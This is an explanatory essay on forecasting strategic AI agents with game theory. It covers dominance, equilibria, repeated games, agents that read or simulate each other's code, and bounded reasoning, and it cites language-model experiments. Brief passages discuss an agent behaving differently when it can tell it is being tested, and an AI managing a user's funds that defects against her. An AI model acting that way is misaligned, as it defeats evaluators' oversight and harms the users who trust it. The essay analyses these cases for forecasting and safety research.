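# Using game theory to forecast what strategic AI agents will do

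## What does a game-theoretic forecast consist of?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose, such as chess, poker, wage bargaining, elections and arms races. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in 1944, and economists, political scientists and biologists later took up the subject. People have more recently applied it to AI agents, which are software that takes a general instruction and then plans and acts on it with little supervision. Those who build, buy or regulate such agents often have to predict what one will do in a situation where nobody has observed it, for example because the agent doesn't exist yet or because nobody would want to stage the situation as a test.

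The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has made forecasting the behaviour of strategic AI agents part of its research agenda. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* says the best current guesses come from some combination of three approaches: extrapolating from how existing models behave, computing equilibria for agents with unlimited computing power, and computing the best strategies for agents with limited computing power. An equilibrium is, loosely, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant would benefit from changing its behaviour alone. The institute also asks whether behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make decisions, could contribute something different.

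Extrapolation starts from real data, but new models need not resemble old ones. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text and, as agents, act through it) play 38 standard games. Across successive generations of OpenAI's small models, the rate of cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A forecaster extrapolating from each company's older models would have been wrong by nearly fifty percentage points, too high for OpenAI and too low for Google. Model size probably explains part of the OpenAI drop, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, but a forecaster still has to guess which differences will matter next.

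Calculating from incentives avoids this dependence on old models, at a price: the forecaster has to assume something about what the agent wants and how well it reasons. The forecaster then

1. writes down the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and how much each values every possible outcome;
2. chooses a solution concept, which is a rule for deciding what behaviour counts as a solution;
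3. solves the game;
4. changes the inputs and solves again, to see whether the answer survives.

### Writing the game down

A *game*, in the technical sense, is the description that the first step produces. Real situations do not come with the players and payoffs already identified, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says that much of the hard work is in turning a situation into something the mathematics can handle.

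A *payoff* is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. It need not be monetary or selfish. If an agent minds when its rival goes bankrupt, its payoffs should reflect that. For many games, only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of three bundles of goods that can be scored 3, 2 and 1 or, equally well, 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When outcomes depend on chance, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because players compare *expected* payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

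A forecast also needs a source for its payoffs. Following Paul Samuelson, many economists define a player's payoffs by whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, which makes "agents maximise their payoffs" true by definition. The definition is harmless, but a forecaster who infers the payoffs from the same behaviour they are meant to predict has forecast nothing. The payoffs have to rest on something else, such as the agent's instructions, its training or its choices in other situations. For AI agents, none of these fully determines the payoffs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the reward that a developer specifies to a contract, which never covers every contingency. The paper treats AI agents as optimisers but argues that nobody can be sure what they optimise.

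The forecaster must also specify carefully what each player knows when it moves. In chess both players see every move, which game theorists call *perfect information*. If two firms commit to secret marketing plans months apart, game theorists treat their moves as simultaneous, because neither firm knows the other's choice when making its own. A player may also have private information about its own payoffs. Game theorists usually model this with a chance move at the start of the game that assigns the player a *type*, one of several possible sets of payoffs. The player learns its type, while the others know only how likely each type is.

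A *strategy* is a complete rule saying what a player does in every situation it might face, including situations that never come up.

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, has very few parts. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

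| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Playing once

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given forecast of the others. Defection is Row's best response to either forecast, which makes it a *dominant action*, one that is best whatever the others do. The game is symmetric, so defection is also dominant for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each have got if both had cooperated.

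Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. At least one player gains by switching from any other cell of the table.

The two solution concepts agree here, but dominance needs weaker assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, the dominance argument needs only that each player knows its own payoffs. The usual conditions that guarantee a Nash equilibrium are much stronger. Where nobody randomises, they include each player already knowing what the others will choose, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers implausible. (These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so players may still reach an equilibrium another way, for instance by long practice.) A forecast based on dominance is therefore safer. Unfortunately,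 most games have no dominant actions, and some have several Nash equilibria, in which case the concept alone does not determine which one to expect.

### Ten rounds

Now suppose the same two players meet for exactly ten rounds. Both know the number of rounds and see every past move, and their payoffs add up across rounds. A player who defects in round three can be punished for it in round four, so one might expect them to play differently.

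Repeating a game increases the number of strategies. A player's rule determines its own moves, so the rule only has to specify a response to each possible record of the other player's moves. Over ten rounds there are 1,023 such records (one before the first round, two before the second, four before the third and so on). With two possible responses to each, the formula in the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives 2<sup>1023</sup> strategies, a 308-digit number that is far too large for the strategies to be listed in a table.

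*Backward induction* gets round this by solving the game from its last move to its first, assuming a best choice at every step. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect, as they would in a one-round game, whatever has happened before. Both can work this out in round nine, so they know that nothing they do will change round ten, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Each player ends up with 10 points, when steady cooperation would have brought 30. Game theorists call this equilibrium *subgame perfect* because the strategies are best responses to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never does.

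Few people think anyone actually plays this way. Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, wrote that he had met nobody who would use backward induction in a similar game, in which a chain store faces one would-be competitor after another. Some of the language models that Affonso tested didn't play that way either, and still cooperated in about 57% of tenth rounds.

One weakness of this logic is that, after four rounds of mutual cooperation, it still requires each player to expect defection in round five. And if cooperating early could make the other player doubt one's rationality and cooperate in return, a rational player would have a reason to try it. Robert Aumann answers this, for games of perfect information, by assuming *common knowledge* of rationality, meaning that each player is rational, each knows this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. No move can disprove what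 the players know, because knowledge, unlike belief, cannot turn out to be false. This assumption preserves the theorem but helps the forecast less, because actual agents have beliefs about their opponents, and those beliefs change with the evidence.

### Changing the inputs

A forecast depends on the payoffs. Suppose whoever runs the system fines each defection by an amount *f*. In a single round, defecting brings 5 − *f* against a cooperator and 1 − *f* against a defector, while cooperating brings 3 and 0 respectively. Defection is dominant if the fine is below 1, and cooperation is dominant if it is above 2. Between 1 and 2, neither action is dominant, because an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. A forecaster who knows the payoffs only roughly can therefore work out how wrong their estimates would have to be for the forecast to fail.

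The known ending matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *p*, so that the induction has no last round to start from. Let both players cooperate until the other defects, and after that defect for ever. A player who sticks to this expects 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Sticking to cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is 1/2 or more. At *p* = 1/2 the expected length of the game is only two rounds. Cooperation is thus an equilibrium in a game that will probably end very soon, and is not one in a game that both players know will last for ten. (Permanent defection remains an equilibrium as well.)

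Private information can undermine a forecast in a similar way, even when everyone knows when the game will end. Suppose the game has only two rounds, and with probability *q* Column has payoffs that make it a reciprocator. A reciprocator plays *tit for tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Otherwise Column has the ordinary payoffs and defects both times. Row will defect in round two regardless. If Row cooperates in round one, it gets 3 + 5 against a reciprocator and 0 + 1 against an ordinary Column. If it defects in round one, it gets 5 + 1 and 1 + 1 respectively. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds 1/3. With more rounds, a smaller *q* can be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a player who is certain of the other's rationality may cooperate, if she thinks the other may believe her to be unsure.

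The remaining input is reasoning power, and the calculations differ for limited and unlimited agents. Against tit for tat over ten rounds, the best reply is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, which gains 2 points but requires the player to keep count. If the memory needed to keep count takes more than 2 points off the player's score, the defection is not worthwhile, and two tit-for-tat players have no reason to change. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) develops this argument, in which tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game once using memory lowers a player's score. Abraham Neyman had reached cooperation differently in 1985, by modelling the players as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. In one case of his result, as *Computer Science and Game Theory* roughly states it, when the machines have between √*n* and *n*² states,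 the *n*-round game has an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 2.5 points a round.

Of these changes, only the fine affects the single-round game. Without it, a player does best by defecting, whatever it believes about the other player and however little it can remember.

### What makes a system strategic

Changing an input is only informative if the agent's behaviour would change with it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy (rule for acting) if its actions had different effects. A firm that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will set a different price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

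Game theory needs systems that respond to how others will react, as well as to incentives. Kenton and colleagues also describe a mouse that turns right because the cheese is usually there, and would turn left if it learned that the cheese had moved. The mouse is an agent by their definition, but the cheese does not react to it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports experiments in which language models set prices against a rival. Some of them at times passed up a price cut that would have raised their profit at the rival's current price, and their written plans referred to the risk that the rival would lower its own prices later. Such plans are further behaviour, not a direct view of the models' internal computation, and the paper treats them as such. When the models could see full price histories and the rival's prices, 96–99% of the plans concerned the opponent,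 compared with 3–6% when the histories were summarised and the rival's prices were hidden. A forecaster who is wrong about what the models can see may therefore expect strategic behaviour where there is little of it.

A player in a game need not be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "chosen" to mean only that an alternative action was available, and its players can be bees, firms or countries. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise defines an agent by function, as a system that produces actions toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes.

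The definition is awkward for AI because it may not count a trained system, on its own, as an agent. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will go on switching it as before. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the people who would have designed it differently is one. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, because the training process adapts to incentives but the finished policy does not. If the incentives change before training, an equilibrium calculation may predict the resulting behaviour. If they change afterwards, the old behaviour may continue unless the system can take in the new incentives as it runs, as a language model can when it reads about them in its instructions.

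### Actions, probabilities and outcomes

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the forecast is a single action, and one observation can refute it. The forecast can't be a single action in *matching pennies*, where Row and Column each choose heads or tails, and Row wins 1 if they match and Column wins 1 if they differ. Whichever actions they choose, the loser would have done better by switching, so no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half. The forecast is then a probability for each action, and testing it takes many plays.

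In equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's prizes. Suppose Row's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 4. Row is willing to mix only if heads and tails are equally good for it. If Column plays heads with probability *q*, that means 4*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/5. Column's probability of heads therefore falls from a half to a fifth. Row's probability has to keep Column indifferent, and Column's prizes haven't changed, so Row still plays heads half the time, even though its prize for matching on heads has risen. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests whether language models respond to the opponent's incentives as the equilibrium requires, by varying one of Row's prizes in a game of this kind and having each model play both roles.

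A probability can also express only the forecaster's ignorance. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, if there is a 1/4 chance that Column is a reciprocator, the forecast is that Column cooperates in round one with probability 1/4, even though neither type of Column randomizes.

An outcome is the combined result of all the players' actions, so forecasting it usually takes more than forecasting one player's action. Dominance is enough to conclude that Row will defect, but whether Row gets 1 or 5 depends on what Column does. A forecaster can therefore predict Row's action correctly and still get the outcome wrong.

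Conversely, the outcome can be certain when the strategies are not. The ten-round game has a great many Nash equilibria, because strategies can differ in what they prescribe for situations that never arise. For example, one equilibrium strategy is to always defect, except that a player who once cooperates by accident keeps cooperating. Yet every equilibrium produces ten rounds of mutual defection. Suppose one included some cooperation. In the last round where anyone cooperated, a cooperating player could gain a point or two by defecting instead, without lowering their later score, since the other player already defects in all the remaining rounds. An observer who has seen only the ten rounds of defection therefore cannot tell which strategies produced them.

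## When do incentives alone settle what an agent will do?

Incentives determine the most when an agent has a dominant action. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player only has to understand its own payoffs to defect. Incentives determine less when a player has to reason about the other player's reasoning to rule out actions, less still when such reasoning rules out nothing but there is only one Nash equilibrium, and least when there are many equilibria. At each step, the players also have to know more about each other. AI agents complicate this ranking because other agents can sometimes read, run or copy them, and any of these can overturn even a forecast based on a dominant action.

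### Ruling actions out

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower number or plus 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6.

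No action is dominant here, since 6 is the best response to 7, 5 is the best response to 6, and so on. But 7 is never a best response. If the other agent might choose 7, then 6 does better. If the other agent will certainly choose something lower, then matching the highest number it might choose does better than 7. So a rational agent won't choose 7. An agent that believes the other is rational can therefore assume it won't choose 7, and the same argument then rules out 6. After seven removals only 0 is left, and each agent gets 2.

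Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced the general idea in 1984. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it survives the repeated removal of every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about which of their remaining strategies the other players will use. With two players, this is the same as repeatedly removing actions that are *dominated*, meaning that some other strategy (possibly a mixed one) does better whatever the other player does.

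The forecast of 0 is definite, but it depends on strong assumptions about what the agents believe. Removing 7 requires only that the agent is rational. Removing 6 also requires it to believe that the other agent is rational. Each later removal adds another layer, so ruling out 1 takes six layers of beliefs about beliefs. A forecaster who trusts only two layers can exclude only 7, 6 and 5. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the example to make a point about safety. If people want the service to be as good as possible, both agents want nearly the right thing, because neither agent's payoff is ever more than 4 away from the quality of the service. They still produce the worst service available.

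In matching pennies, removal eliminates nothing, because each action is the best response to something the other player might do. A, who wants to match, might play heads because it expects B to play heads. B, who wants to mismatch, might play heads because it expects A to play tails. A might play tails because it expects B to play tails, and B might play tails because it expects A to play heads. That leads back to A playing heads, so the reasoning is circular.

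### A single equilibrium

Matching pennies does have exactly one equilibrium, including in the uneven version where A's prize for matching on heads is 4.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

As before, each player's probability has to leave the other indifferent, so A plays heads half the time and B plays heads a fifth of the time. No other pair of probabilities works, because if one player has a single best action, the other has a single best reply to it, and the first player then wants to switch.

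B's reaction takes away much of what A would gain from the larger prize. A wins just as often as when both prizes were 1, but four in five of its wins now earn the small prize. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but would have risen to 1.25 if B had not reacted.

When B plays heads a fifth of the time, A does equally well with any action, so A has no reason to prefer playing heads exactly half the time. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) avoid this problem by interpreting the probabilities as beliefs, so neither player has to randomize. A believes that B will play heads with probability one fifth, and B believes that A will play heads with probability one half.

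Aumann and Brandenburger prove that two players' beliefs about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes about its own choice. In the pennies game, suppose A thinks B might take either action. A knows B is rational, so both actions must be best for B given B's belief about A, which is true only if that belief is one half. The same argument from B's side shows that A's belief about B is one fifth. The result doesn't require common knowledge, which many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had thought necessary.

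With three or more players, two of them can disagree about a third, and then no single mixed strategy describes what the others expect of that player. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case adds the assumptions that any differences in the players' beliefs come only from differences in their information, and that their beliefs about each other's actions are common knowledge. Their counterexamples show that the theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped, though players can still reach an equilibrium by chance.

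Knowing what another agent believes about you seems like a demanding requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain. That seems plausible, but it is a special situation, and a forecaster who uses an equilibrium should be able to identify what gives the agents similar knowledge of each other's beliefs.

There is also a question of how the players could have worked out such beliefs. Zambrano (2004), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, considers two competing firms that each decide how much to produce. Suppose each firm treats the other's output as a fixed number that it happens not to know. Its own best output then depends on what it believes, so neither firm behaves in the way the other assumes. Each could allow for a rival whose output depends on its beliefs, but this makes its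 own best rule more complicated as well, and that rule again falls outside what the rival had considered. Zambrano proves a general version for a large class of games. If players consider a wide enough range of decision rules, and could in principle anticipate each other's choices, then the rules they consider possible can't include a rational one. This does not contradict Aumann and Brandenburger, but it means that their players may be in equilibrium while being wrong about how the other one chose. (Whether players can instead learn an equilibrium from experience is a separate question, with similar difficulties.)

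### When the result is easier to forecast than the move

These worries matter much less in a two-player *zero-sum* game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. The pennies game becomes zero-sum if B pays A's prizes and gets nothing for a mismatch. If A then plays heads a fifth of the time, it averages 4 × 1/5 = 4/5 when B plays heads and 1 × 4/5 = 4/5 when B plays tails. A can therefore guarantee itself an average of 4/5 without having to predict what B will do. B can also keep A's average down to 4/5 without a prediction, by playing heads a fifth of the time.

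Game theorists call this number the *value* of the game, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one. If such a game has several equilibria, they all give the same value. So a forecaster can say what two competent players will average over many rounds while having little idea what either will do in the next one. A player that makes mistakes may get less.

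The earlier version of the game, in which B simply wants a mismatch, shows why the zero-sum condition matters. A's equilibrium payoff is also 4/5, but playing heads half the time does not guarantee it. If B always plays tails, A averages only 1/2. The accuracy of a forecast of A's payoff therefore depends on how accurately B's behaviour is forecast.

### Forecasts multiply

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives payoffs for the *stag hunt*, a standard coordination game. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 2. Each player does best by matching the other's action, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 1/2. Every action is rationalizable, and even a forecaster who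 knows the payoffs perfectly can't tell from them which equilibrium to expect.

Two players can also each choose an action from a different equilibrium and reach an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. Clifton's other example is *chicken*, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. There are two equilibria without randomising, and in each, only one driver swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and if both act on that preference, they crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each drives straight with probability 1/10, so they crash one time in a hundred.

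The number of equilibria can grow very quickly with the number of options. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice and Bob, who want to meet in Paris and have to pick the same café. It is an equilibrium for both to go to any one café, or for both to randomise over any group of two or more cafés in the right proportions. Three cafés give seven equilibria, and ten give 1,023.

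Repetition has a similar effect on the prisoner's dilemma. The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is always at least 1/2. In a game that never ends, players may instead multiply each payoff by a *discount factor*, a number below 1, for every round they wait for it. The discount factor must also be at least 1/2, because a round that counts half as much has the same weight as one that happens half the time. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting once (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection (here 5 − 1). With the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, 4 in place of 5, the threshold is 1/3.

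Cooperation is only one possible outcome of a repeated game. The *folk theorem*, a family of results about such games, says roughly that if players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game allows can arise in some equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to by acting together. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. So there is an equilibrium in which Column always cooperates while Row defects in three rounds out of ten. Row averages 3.6 and Column averages 2.1, which Column accepts because the alternative is getting 1 in every round from then on. A forecaster can therefore use the incentives to set a lower limit on each player's average payoff, but can infer little else from them.

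Small changes in the situation can also have large effects. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe work by Moon and Conitzer on players in a social network, where news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and others may punish it. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went suddenly from everyone to nobody.

### Choosing among equilibria

One proposal is that players look for an equilibrium that stands out. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. He called such solutions *focal points*. If the cafés in the café game are equally good, players can't use the payoffs to choose between them, but they might choose one because its name is famous.

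A focal point depends on what the players notice and expect others to notice, and none of that appears in the payoffs. A forecaster who shares the players' culture can often guess the focal point. Such guesses are less reliable for AI agents, and UK AISI warns that AIs coordinating without communicating may settle on different actions from the ones people would expect.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for ways to use the payoffs to choose among equilibria. One obvious criterion is to choose the equilibrium that is best for everybody, which is mutual cooperation in the stag hunt. Their other main criterion, *risk dominance*, favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium where both players take the action that does better on average against an opponent who is equally likely to do either.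 With Clifton's payoffs, cooperating and defecting both average 1.5 against such an opponent, so the criterion selects neither. Defecting becomes risk dominant if a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 2, which raises the average for defecting to 1.75, while cooperating becomes risk dominant if a lone defector gets 1.5.

Half a point either way therefore reverses the forecast, even though mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1. When the defector gets 2.5, the two criteria also select different equilibria. As far as the theory goes, I don't expect the payoffs alone to resolve this, because a rule for choosing among equilibria works only if the players use it and expect each other to use it.

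### Players that can read each other's code

Everything so far assumes that a player's choice can't affect what the other player does in the same round. That assumption can fail when the players are programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each person submits a program that can read the other's text before acting. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each person gets 3. If one person submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though there are no later rounds in which to punish defection.

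Defection is the dominant action in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but no program is dominant when the players instead choose programs that can read each other's code. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for these program games, so a single round can have about as wide a range of equilibrium payoffs as endless repetition. It is still an equilibrium for both players to choose programs that always defect.

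His program is very fragile. Adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect against it, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look at what the other program will do, however its code is written. One of these, DUPOC, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

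Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. Each seems to be waiting for the other, and when Critch and colleagues put the case to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both would defect. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if there is a short proof that both cooperate, both programs will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem in logic states that a system able to prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version for proofs of limited length applies here, so the proof exists and the programs find it.

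CUPOD looks friendlier because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, but by the same reasoning, two CUPODs defect against each other. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two must play opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

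A simpler design runs the opponent's program instead of proving things about it. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which runs its own simulation in turn, until one simulated program cooperates by chance. Each program above it in the chain then copies that cooperation. A program that always defects gets only 1.04 on average against this design. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) shows that the program also cooperates with ones that search for proofs, so the two designers don't have to agree on a method.

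With three players, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the process might never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that limits the depth of the simulations. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs of this kind can't reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem.

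Real agents will seldom see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, without randomising, partial access adds no new equilibrium outcomes to the original game if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness, because the agent can behave differently on any input it can tell apart from a test. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was higher. A forecaster therefore has to ask what one agent can find out about the other's behaviour, rather than how much of its code it can see.

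### When one player can simulate the other

Often only one side has this kind of access, and using it costs something. In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes the full $150,000. Without simulation, she expects the AI to defect, so she declines. With simulation, she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do.

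Walking away is still an equilibrium, but a new one is better for both. In it, the company has its AI defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Simulating saves her $100,000 in the 7% of cases where the AI would defect, an average of $7,000, which equals the cost of simulating. Defecting gets the company $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which equals what it would get by cooperating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

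As in the uneven pennies game, each side's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. If simulation takes fewer resources, the company defects less, while Alice simulates no more often than before.

Simulation can also do harm, and it can overturn a dominant action. Kovařík and colleagues give this game, in which Row may be able to simulate Column:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
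| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is dominant for Column, so without simulation Row plays down and gets 2. But if Column expects Row to simulate it and respond, Column gets 1 from left and 2 from right, so it plays right and Row gets 1. Free simulation adds this equilibrium to the old one, and if someone pays Row to simulate, the old one disappears. Row is worse off in the new equilibrium, even though it could have chosen not to simulate. In another example, both players lose because one could simulate the other's choice of password and steal their joint profits, so the other never agrees to work with it. In zero-sum games, simulation can only help the simulator.

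These results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues expect the second condition to become harder to meet as AI agents grow more capable.

### Copies

An AI agent may also meet a copy of itself, for instance when two people use the same model to negotiate. The dominance argument for defection compares an agent's two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. But an agent facing an exact copy might reason that the copy will choose whatever it chooses, so it should cooperate. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, as Conitzer and Oesterheld explain. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its action causes, so it defects. One that follows *evidential decision theory* considers what its action is evidence for, so it cooperates. Both agents face the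 same payoffs, so a forecaster needs to know how an agent reasons as well as what it wants.

Near-copies can cooperate without settling that dispute if they can see how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two people each choose a threshold for their agent, which cooperates only if a noisy measure of the difference between the agents is no higher than the threshold. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives the defector 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one person lowers theirs by a small amount *x*. Their agent now defects with probability 2*x*, which gains them 2*x* on average. But the gap also makes the other agent defect with probability *x*, which loses them 3*x* on average,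 so lowering the threshold leaves them worse off by *x*.

The paper proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, a similarity score can support all the outcomes that full access to each other's code can. Any particular measure supports far fewer outcomes, and under some natural conditions the best equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma is unique and treats both players equally. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. In the paper's experiments, neural networks that started at random and were trained to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves.

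## How are agents forecast when they reason imperfectly?

The forecasts so far have mostly assumed that players work out their best responses without error, which people often fail to do. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports an experiment very similar to the service game of the last section. Two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and whoever claimed more also pays a fixed transfer to the other. As in the service game, each player wants to undercut the other, so repeated removal leaves only the lowest claim, 180, whether the transfer is large or small.

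Fifty people played the game once with a transfer of 180 cents and once with a transfer of 5. With the large transfer, close to 80% claimed 180. With the small transfer, about as many claimed 300, and the average claim was 280. The theory forecasts a claim of 180 in both versions, so it was right about the first but about as wrong as it could be about the second. Practice doesn't necessarily bring claims closer to the forecast. Goeree and Holt describe a repeated version, with claims from 80 to 200 and a transfer of 5, in which the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 over the first five rounds.

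*Bounded rationality* means decision-making limited by computation, knowledge or error. Most models of it for games that people play only once assume that people reason only a few steps ahead, that they make mistakes, more often when the mistakes reduce their payoff only a little, or both.

### A few steps of reasoning

In a *level-k model*, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. A forecaster has to specify what level 0 does and the share of players at each level.

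The standard illustration is a guessing game. Everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody should guess higher than that. If nobody does, nobody should guess above 44, and repeating this reasoning leaves only 0.

Level-0 players guess at random and average 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two-thirds of 50, which is 33. Level-2 players guess 22, level-3 players guess 15, and the guesses of higher-level players approach 0.

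*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an average first guess of about 37 in this game. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a level-2 player would have come close to winning, and a player who guessed the equilibrium, 0, would have lost. Guesses moved towards 0 in later rounds, a result that Nagel's *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing* also reports. Other researchers have since found players at levels 1 to 3 in every group they tested, but 0 was a common choice only among newspaper readers and game theorists.

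A player who guesses 33 may have reasoned well past the first step and concluded that the others would average 50. Her level therefore depends partly on what she expects of her opponents, so a level measured against strangers may not be the same against experts.

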